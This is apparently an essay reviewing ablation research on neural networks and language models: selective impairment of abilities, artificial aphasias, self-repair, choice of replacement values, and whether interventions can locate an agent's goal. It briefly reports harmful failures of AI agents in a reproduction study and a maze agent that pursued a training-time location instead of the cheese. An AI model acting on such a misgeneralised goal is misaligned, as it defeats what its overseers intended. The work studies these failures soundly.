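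Researchers may learn little from a failure that does not recur, particularly if they made only a few attempts. Zero harmful runs out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and zero out of 30 with about 11%. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, but with millions of users the model would produce it every day.

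The rebuilt situation may also lack whatever caused the original failure. In 51 of the 108 rebuilt versions that Wang and colleagues first ran, none of the five models reproduced the harm. Older or weaker models then reproduced it in 23 of these without any changes. In another 16, it appeared after the researchers gave the agents more turns or corrected the set-up, for example by restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

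## Can the abilities of language models be impaired separately?

Researchers can repeat an ablation exactly, as often as necessary, rather than wait for a failure to recur. Most of the networks in the dispute over double dissociations were tiny, but in 2026 several groups ablated much larger language models and reached conclusions that appear contradictory. Some found that different abilities depend on different neurons, some found that damaged models fail very differently from people with brain damage, and others could produce specific language disorders almost at will.

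### Misleading a few thousand neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks covered language, mostly grammar, and twenty covered formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine covered physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine covered social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each of these four domains corresponds to a different network of areas in the human brain, although many of the tasks have never been used in brain-scanning studies.

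Every task consisted of pairs of inputs that differed slightly but had different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "the key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues estimated how much each neuron mattered for a task:

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × effect of a small change in activation on the answer

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to "key" and "keys" and its response affects the choice between "is" and "are". For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

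They then tested whether the neurons that mattered for one task also mattered for another. While the model worked on an original question from the second task, they set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The domains differed considerably:

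| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence for separate parts is clearest for language. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected the other domains, and ablating the other domains' neurons lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. This satisfies the crossed comparison that Shallice proposed for patients. It is also better evidence than most pairs of patients provide, because the researchers damaged identical copies of each model and averaged over all 2,070 pairs of tasks instead of selecting the most striking ones. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences were not statistically significant.

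The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Some formal reasoning tasks are closely related, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

This kind of ablation also adds false information, because it gives the neurons values that point to the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activations, which removes information without adding false information. The drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Other domains lost only about 0.6 points, so the damage was still selective, but the model kept most of each ability. The neurons carry information that the answer normally depends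 on, but the model can often answer correctly without it.

The separation is also a matter of degree. Ablating the top 5% of neurons in the same model reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, so the less important neurons were much less specialised. Even tasks from the same domain had mostly different top neurons. Their average overlap was 12.9% (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either), which is equivalent to sharing about 23% of each set. The overlap was 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

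### Similar questions or similar reasoning

Tasks in one domain also use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The neurons could therefore be responding to a question's topic or format rather than to the reasoning it needs.

To check whether similar wording alone could produce the four groups, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would get 25%. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question. If similar wording were enough, the four groups should have appeared in GPT-2 too, since it can represent what the words mean. Instead, GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. With the language tasks left out, same-domain overlap was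 only 1.6 times cross-domain overlap, and the difference was barely significant.

This is useful evidence, but GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than its ability to reason. The top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37, so its overlaps are bound to be noisy. An early training snapshot of one of the six large models, taken before it could do the reasoning tasks, would be a closer comparison.

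Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their text was. These groups matched the four domains with a score of at most 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons scored 0.78. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers controlled for text similarity, but the effect was much smaller with the best measure of similarity (0.14) than with the three cruder ones (0.38 to 0.47). Similar questions probably explain some but not all of the apparent modularity.

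### Separation that single neurons do not show

Han and colleagues looked for specialised neurons and found them. The abilities could have been separate even without such neurons. For example, a network could use a number *a* for grammar and a number *b* for arithmetic, with one neuron carrying *a* + *b* and another carrying *a* − *b*. Later layers could then recover *a* by averaging the two activations and *b* by halving their difference.

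If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Switching off the first neuron changes the recovered values of *a* and *b* to 1 and −1, which disrupts both abilities. But subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron leaves activations of 1 and −1. Later layers then recover *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so grammar fails and arithmetic survives, although neither neuron is specialised. Rotating the neurons' axes by 45 degrees lines them up with the directions of *a* and *b*.

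In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for this kind of hidden separation at three levels. The strictest requires two abilities to use different neurons. The next allows a rotation of the axes, and the loosest also allows the axes to stretch and to meet at angles other than 90 degrees. At each level, they trained a change of coordinates so that one group of coordinates, or subspace, contained enough information for one task, a second contained enough for the other, and a remainder held everything else. They then set one subspace to zero throughout new trials and measured accuracy on both tasks.

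They summarised the results in a double dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two unintended drops

If the result is negative, the index is zero. A positive index means that the two ablations pass the crossed comparison. For example, Saha and colleagues trained ten small networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. At the loosest level they obtained these average accuracies:

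| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing scores 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 in these networks. Removing the remainder lowered the score on each task by about 15 points, which suggests that the tasks also share some mechanisms. The index here was near zero for separate neurons and for a rotation, so only the loosest level revealed the separation.

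The main comparison used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used a function called softplus to turn each unit's input into its activation, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Earlier research had found specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. The index for these two tasks was:

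| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| With stretched and slanted axes | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for separate units in the tanh network raised its index only to 0.08. Someone who had damaged the network unit by unit would have concluded that the two tasks were inseparable.

A stroke kills cells, so researchers who study brain injuries could miss this kind of separation. In an artificial network, researchers can remove any direction they can find.

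Saha and colleagues have weaker evidence about language models. Their abstract describes grammar and meaning as separating under ablation, but their experiments on three language models did not ablate anything. They checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in one subspace shared its grammar, and whether its nearest neighbours in another shared its meaning. The neighbours matched much better after a change of axes than with separate neurons. This shows that information about grammar can be separated from information about meaning, but not that damage would impair one ability and spare the other. In the motion and colour networks, separable information did not guarantee separate impairments. Activity along one direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well, and activity along another did the same for colour, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half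 a percentage point.

### Damaging whole weight matrices

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about one billion parameters by setting weights to zero, without trying to find the parts behind a particular ability. Each time, they chose one layer and one of its seven main weight matrices, and erased 25%, 50%, 75% or all of that matrix. Four of the seven matrices belong to attention and the other three to the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position in the text separately.

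The damaged models produced 112,426 outputs on tests of description, comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

Damage to the feed-forward part led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words. The difference appeared in all five models and remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, but it was small. Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs and attention damage in 56.8%, and the largest shift in any one symptom was about two percentage points. Both kinds of damage therefore caused the same problems in slightly different proportions, and neither removed one ability while sparing another.

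The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with grammar and many problems with meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. In a model with seven billion parameters, erasing a matrix in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

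### Whether damaged models resemble patients

Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, in the same way. Five thousand came from people with aphasia and the rest from healthy speakers. The symptoms were the same, but their frequencies were very different:

| Symptom | Human responses | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
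| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The models always chose the most probable next word, which makes loops more likely, so the last row probably exaggerates the difference. But the combinations of symptoms also differed between humans and models. In a smaller sample that speech specialists had checked, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Roll and colleagues infer that the typical patterns of aphasia come from how human brains are organised and are not inevitable in every damaged system that uses language. Their results support this for random damage to one matrix at a time, which does not closely resemble the damage from a stroke.

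Other studies have reported closer matches. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the parts of two models that contributed most when the models learned to imitate patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Disabling the parts linked to either type caused more systematic, aphasia-like declines than disabling the same number at random, which shows that the chosen parts matter for language. However, the main outcome was a single severity score, which cannot by itself show that a model had one type of aphasia and not the other.

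*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses patients' data to build a formula that predicts where a person's brain damage lies from the kinds of errors they make, then applies it to the errors of a damaged model that names pictures. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted lesion resembled the real lesions of the five patients with the most similar errors more closely than expected by chance. But the formula uses only the proportion of each kind of error. A program that produced errors at random in those proportions would do equally well, so the result provides little evidence about how the model works inside.

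Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, asked more specifically whether the same model has trouble with the same pictures as patients do. They compared it with 88 patients on 175 pictures. Because the model has no stage at which it assembles the sounds of a word, they predicted in advance that its errors of meaning would fall on the same pictures as the patients' errors, but that its sound-based errors would not.

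This is largely what they found. The model's and patients' rates correlated across pictures for six of eight kinds of response, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The exceptions were real words that merely sound like the right one and invented words unrelated to it, with correlations of about 0.1. The explanation fits less well with the correlation for invented words that do sound like the right one. On difficult pictures, the patients' most common kind of error was never the model's most common kind, apart from giving no answer. A model can resemble patients in which pictures are hard for it and still differ from them in how it fails, which is what Roll and colleagues measured.

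### Searching for a particular disorder

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like a patient with aphasia. The researchers could produce such disorders almost at will. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and garbled text that only machines produce. They then asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

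The search first removes each head on its own and ranks the heads by how much this raises the classifier's probability for the target disorder. It then removes the heads one by one in that order, keeping the earlier ones out, until the probability passes 0.5. Finally, it restores any head it can while keeping the probability above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, story and target. Six methods that chose the damage from patients' transcripts, without guidance from the classifier, succeeded in only 2 to 10 of the 42. In Llama-2-13B, removing 101 heads reduced a fluent story to fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier both guided the search and defined success, but human experts agreed with its label for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

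The damage was much less specific than the answers suggest. For the same model and story, the sets of heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance. Heads whose removal made an answer more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too. When the researchers gave the damaged models the other story and five further prompts, the models still had general language problems, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the disorder the search had targeted.

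The same researchers got better results on new prompts without damaging the model. They averaged its activations while it read transcripts from one group of patients, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the resulting direction to its activations as it wrote. On these prompts, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers written with the Broca direction and 13 of 77 written with the Wernicke direction. At least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of 77 answers written with the Wernicke direction and 9 of 76 written with the Broca direction. These results suggest that directions can distinguish the disorders better than sets of heads do, much as Saha and colleagues would expect. But adding a direction may just make the model imitate a way of speaking, so the results do not show that the model has a separate ability that damage could remove.

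### Why the findings are mostly compatible

The neurons that Han and colleagues found for different kinds of reasoning lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. Erasing a random half of a weight matrix in one of those layers would disturb several kinds of reasoning at once. So we should expect the weak specialisation that Roll and colleagues found even if the specialised neurons are real. To contradict Han and colleagues, someone would have to ablate the same selected neurons and find that unrelated abilities suffered just as much.

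Whether abilities can be impaired separately also depends on which ones are compared. Grammar and arithmetic have little in common, whereas telling a story grammatically and telling it sensibly both require a model to produce connected text. Overlap between the Broca and Wernicke heads is therefore no evidence against a separation between language and arithmetic. Saha and colleagues found the same contrast in small networks. Whichever change of axes they allowed, the index never rose above about 0.05 when one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to compare them after a delay or while ignoring a distraction.

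The amount of searching explains much of the remaining difference. Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and tested them on others, so nothing in their procedure favoured a dissociation. The search for aphasia repeatedly adjusted the damage until the model's output resembled the disorder. Llama-2-13B has 1,600 attention heads, so it isn't surprising that some of the enormous number of possible combinations produce a particular kind of bad storytelling. As with the best of 50 ablations of the cup robot, success after a long search is weak evidence that the model has a separate part for the impaired ability.

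These studies have not yet shown both that damage can impair a large language model's grammar while sparing its grasp of meaning and that it can do the reverse.

### A fact about the network or about the search

Saha and colleagues also found their modules by searching, in their case over possible changes of axes. At the loosest level, the search can stretch and slant the axes, which can turn any two non-parallel directions into separate axes, so separating two signals at a single moment is easy. The procedure also kept whichever version of the axes had produced the largest intended drops during training, and it started the loosest search from the best rotation. Some of the rise from 0.37 to 0.47 may therefore come from the greater freedom of the search.

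However, the search cannot produce a dissociation in every case. In the networks that reported motion or colour, the learned axes had an average index of 0.26 in this test, compared with 0.0009 for random axes with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for axes trained on shuffled answers. Results were also near zero for tasks with shared computations, even though the search had the same freedom there. The final measurements used new trials, in which the effects of the ablation had to pass through the working network.

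I think these controls show that the network really does have directions whose removal impairs one task and largely spares the other, however they were found. Calling them modules also implies that the network's other behaviour divides along the same lines, which new trials of the same two tasks cannot test. The heads that produced aphasia on one story had a real effect too, but they did not predict which disorder would appear on the next. Another search might also find quite different directions that separate the two tasks equally well, which would leave little reason to call either set the network's own modules.

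A better experiment would use a large language model and split each domain's tasks into two sets. Researchers would use the first set to search for one subspace for language and one for formal reasoning. Without adjusting either subspace further, they would then remove each in turn while the model did the second set. They would replace the removed activity with its average, because zeros or misleading values could put the rest of the network into a state it would never normally reach.

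Researchers would need to repeat the search from several starting points and report every result. They would also need to run equally long searches on mixed groups, each containing some language tasks and some formal ones, to measure how much separation the search can produce where no real division exists.

If the subspaces are part of how the network is organised, different searches should find nearly the same ones, and the double dissociation should carry over to the unseen tasks far more strongly than it does for the mixed groups. If it appears only on the tasks used in the search, the search has found a way to disrupt those tasks rather than a module. The researchers should also ablate the most important individual neurons, chosen using the same first half of the tasks and matched for how much ablating them impairs those tasks. If this separates the unseen tasks equally well, using subspaces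 instead of neurons has revealed nothing new.

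## Does the rest of a network go on working as before?

When researchers replace a part's activity with its average, as in the experiment just proposed, the rest of the network may not go on working as before. The assumption that it does is called subtractivity. Neuropsychologists can rarely check it, because usually nobody recorded the patient's brain activity before the injury. Researchers can check it in an artificial network by running the same input through the intact and ablated versions and comparing the activity of every remaining unit.

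In one sense, the rest of an artificial network always goes on working as before. Ablation doesn't change the other weights, so each remaining part still applies the same rule to its input. But a part that receives different input usually produces different output, which can hide the damage or add to it.

### Two units that can each do the job

Suppose the cup robot opens its gripper when a release signal reaches at least 1. Two units, U and V, each output 1 when the cup is over the shelf, and the signal is their sum:

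| Removed | U | V | Release signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | Robot releases the cup |
| U | 0 | 1 | 1 | Robot releases the cup |
| V | 1 | 0 | 1 | Robot releases the cup |
| U and V | 0 | 0 | 0 | Robot keeps holding the cup |

A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but the robot cannot release the cup when both are removed. The researcher would be wrong even though the remaining unit does exactly what it did before, as subtractivity requires.

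Suppose V instead outputs 1 minus U's output over the shelf. In the intact robot, U outputs 1 and V outputs 0. Removing U raises V's output to 1, and the robot still releases the cup. Removing V alone changes nothing, and removing both again makes the robot fail. V now looks just like a unit with no function. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, in general, a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activity in the intact network and the same effect when removed alone, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. A researcher has to remove U first to see that V is a backup.

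### Self-repair in language models

Some parts of language models behave rather like the second version of V. Researchers use the term self-repair for cases where other parts of a network make up for an ablated one within the same run.

While studying how GPT-2 small finishes sentences about two people, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that ablating some attention heads changed what others did, as they report in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply that person's name. The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and "Mary" should score higher than "John". Three attention heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. When the researchers ablated these heads, some other heads that do not normally copy the name started to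 do so.

Gong and colleagues measured how much backup heads hide the effect of ablating name movers. In the intact model, "Mary" led "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers reduced the lead only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

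Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, which is the size of the repair. Someone who looked only at the final score would credit the head with less than half of its direct contribution.

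Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suspected it because dropout randomly switches units off during training, which trains the network to work without them. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, it could be negligible on one word and so large on another that removing the head improved the prediction.

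Some of the repair comes from two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the score of a name the model is already about to produce. With the name movers ablated, these heads have less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to them. Another source is normalisation, which divides the model's final activations by their overall size. Ablating a head often makes that size smaller, so everything that remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling, which doesn't involve any part of the network taking over the head's work, could account for about 30% of self-repair.

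### Repair without a response to damage

The term "self-repair" suggests that the network detects damage and reacts to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already present in the intact model. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the correct answer. Instead of switching these neurons off, the researchers changed their signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral one (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct answer:

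contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the main signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly it depends on that signal. Most components changed steadily, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first and then jump. Lines fitted to three values of λ explained 65% to 91% of the variation in contributions at two values in between, depending on the model. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components. It was negative for 52 of these, which means they contributed more as the main signal weakened. The second version of V follows the same kind of rule and has no means of detecting damage.

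Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components linked to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportions may not apply elsewhere. Their test also can't exclude a gentle curve. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small on the name task followed the same rule. I find this explanation more plausible than a reserve system for damage that never occurs in normal use.

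Parts of undamaged models commonly oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, and reverses more when the previous layer adds more. This cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but belongs to one of the two families without the pattern.

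Self-repair may produce a misleading dissociation by protecting one ability and not another. If the cup robot had a backup for gripping but none for placing, ablating a part that serves both would impair only placing. The part would then seem to be specialised for placing, much as Chater's fruit-picker with an injured right hand seems to have lost only the ability to write.

### What to put in place of the missing part

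A neuron in a running network always has some output, so a researcher who ablates it must choose a replacement value. Suppose a neuron in the cup robot outputs 2 when the shelf is on the left and 8 when it is on the right, and the two positions are equally common.

Zero ablation sets the neuron's output to 0, a value it never has in ordinary use. Later parts of the network may respond as if the shelf were further left than any in training. They may also depend on the neuron's average output as a constant, in which case zero ablation removes more than the information about the shelf.

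Mean ablation sets the output to 5. This preserves the constant and removes the difference between left and right. But the intact neuron never outputs 5 either, and later parts of the network may respond as if there were a shelf in the middle.

Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input, so the value is always 2 or 8. Each value is normal on its own, but when the shelf is on the left, the neuron may output 8 while all the others still indicate left, a combination that never occurred in training.

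*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resampling ablation because they keep a model closer to its usual activity. Both methods remove only information that varies across a chosen set of inputs, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had averaged over their original sentences, in which one name always appears twice, the average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the model uses to find the answer.

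Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the network needed, from spoofing, which inserts information that misleads it. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Zero, the mean and a random sample also carry no information about the current input, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

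The best constant also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of test cases. If the robot's shelf were on the left in nine trials out of ten, a constant near 2 would make the neuron look almost unnecessary.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only normalisation could respond to the ablation. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been helping to produce it. Zero ablation alone would have made the head look harmful. In other cases the conclusion holds but the size of the effect changes. When Han and colleagues repeated their ablations of specialised neurons with zeros, accuracy in two of the four domains fell by 8.5 and 6.2 points on tasks within the domain and by 0.7 points on other tasks. The damage was still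 selective, but far smaller than misleading values had caused in formal reasoning.

### When a second lesion restores a function

Parts of a network can interact in stranger ways than one compensating for another. Neuroscientists used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. They removed each neuron in turn, then each connection.

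Removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections barely changed the score, but cutting just one of those connections, the neuron's connection to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

When neuron 0 is the most active output neuron, the player does nothing. One input neuron excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, its activity builds up until, after about 150 time steps, it exceeds that of the neuron for moving right and firing, and the player freezes. When the researchers also cut the connection from the input neuron, neuron 0 never became the most active, and the network played normally again.

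Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion restores a function that the first one disrupted. The best-known example is the Sprague effect, named after James Sprague's experiments on cats in the 1960s. A cat that had lost the visual cortex on one side of its brain ignored objects on the opposite side of its view. Damaging a midbrain structure on the undamaged side of the brain restored its ability to turn towards them. One theory is that the second lesion removes inhibition coming from a competing region. The game network could not heal or rewire itself, so fixed connections are enough to produce such an effect.

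The loop was necessary for playing well only because another connection did harm. Removing elements one at a time showed that the loop mattered but did not reveal the harmful connection, because cutting that connection alone had little effect.

To find such interactions, the researchers removed elements in many combinations and calculated each element's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the loss from removing an element when various others are already missing. In the first version of the two-unit robot, removing U has no effect if V is present and eliminates the whole ability if V is gone. U's value, averaged over the two possible orders of removal, is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and so is V's. Removing each unit alone would have given both a value of zero.

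The game network's 51 connections can be removed in more than two quadrillion combinations, so the researchers sampled 1,000 orders of removal per element. The loop was again the most important connection. The input to neuron 0 now had a large negative value, meaning the network did better without it on average, and neuron 0 itself went from almost no importance to being the most important neuron. These averages showed which elements to examine, but the researchers had to record the neurons' activity to find out why the player froze.

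### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even testing every combination may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 subnetworks still gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent readings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

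They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons that might carry its intermediate results. They changed those neurons' activity and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

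The count of subnetworks makes the disagreement look worse than it is. In the first version of the two-unit robot, U alone, V alone and the pair would each pass the same test, but they are compatible descriptions of one redundant mechanism. The test shows that a subnetwork can do the job alone, but not that the intact network relies on it. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they disagree about the intermediate steps, even though both passed a causal test.

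Larger networks had more explanations. The median number was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from these tiny networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show that it does.

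Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used an automated search to find the circuit, or set of connections, that each model uses to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The search returned different circuits for common and rare words, but the circuits for common words generally worked on rare words, and vice versa. Repeated searches on words of the same frequency also returned different circuits. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from which redundant connections the search happened to keep, rather than from separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

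The researchers also ran the search on small networks that they had trained to use different components for two rules, and the search detected the difference. This control makes it less likely that they found no separate mechanisms for common and rare words simply because the method was too weak.

### Making an ablation more trustworthy

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that ablation results depend on three choices that researchers often leave unstated: the replacement value, the inputs used to obtain it and the measure of performance. Reporting these choices is the minimum, and repeating the experiment with a different replacement value is better. Zero and the mean disturb a network in different ways, so an effect that appears with both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

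Researchers should also record what the remaining parts do. If their outputs change, repeating the ablation with those outputs held at their original values shows how much the parts were compensating. This also creates an artificial state: in the second version of the two-unit robot, for example, V would stay at 0 with U missing, which cannot happen under V's own rule. The result is best read alongside the ordinary ablation, as an estimate of the damage that compensation hid.

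Testing all combinations is impossible in a large model, but a search can start from a part that already seems important. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked every other head by how much more its removal then mattered. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, and the figure fell to 40%. So the method found heads that back up the name movers in particular, rather than heads that matter more after any damage. On other mechanisms, its ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair.

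Removing directions instead of heads, as Saha and colleagues did, can also mislead researchers, because changing activity along a direction can alter behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. The effect alone therefore does not show that the intact network uses that direction.

Finally, averages can hide errors that cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should compute exclusive-or but always returns the first of its two inputs, so it is right half the time. Suppose a researcher believes that it returns the second input. If that were true, replacing a pair of inputs with another pair that has the same second input would never change the program's answer. The average error stays at one half after these replacements, so the false belief passes the test. The mistake shows up only in individual answers. Replacing the inputs 0 and 1 with 1 and 1,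 for example, keeps the second input the same but changes the answer from 0 to 1.

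## Can intervention locate a goal, and not only an ability?

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only what a network can no longer do. If the cup robot sets cups down anywhere after a researcher ablates part of its network, it may have lost either the goal of putting them on the left or the skill of placing them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. A goal is closer to a disposition, so to find one, a researcher has to change what the machine does without reducing its abilities.

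### What an edit would have to do

Suppose the robot's network contains a state that stands for "cup on the left", and a researcher changes it to stand for "cup on the right" instead of deleting it. If the robot then carries cups to the right, from new starting positions and around any obstacle in the way, the state was probably a represented goal. Damage could make the robot drop cups in many places, but is very unlikely to make it deliver them skilfully to one new place. The redirection criterion is met when changing one internal state directs behaviour towards a new outcome and leaves the skill intact.

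Some edits seem to redirect the robot but don't change its goal. Forcing the motor commands for "right" would move the arm to the right, but the arm would hit the obstacle. An edit could also make the network register the shelf as being on the right, and the robot would then go right because it is still aiming for the shelf. Moving the objects would distinguish this change in perception from a change in goal. An edit that changed the goal from the shelf to the bin should send the robot to the bin wherever the bin is, while an edit to the shelf's apparent position should send it to the same spot every time.

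### A maze agent with an editable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the cheese-seeking mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved it elsewhere and examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. In others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

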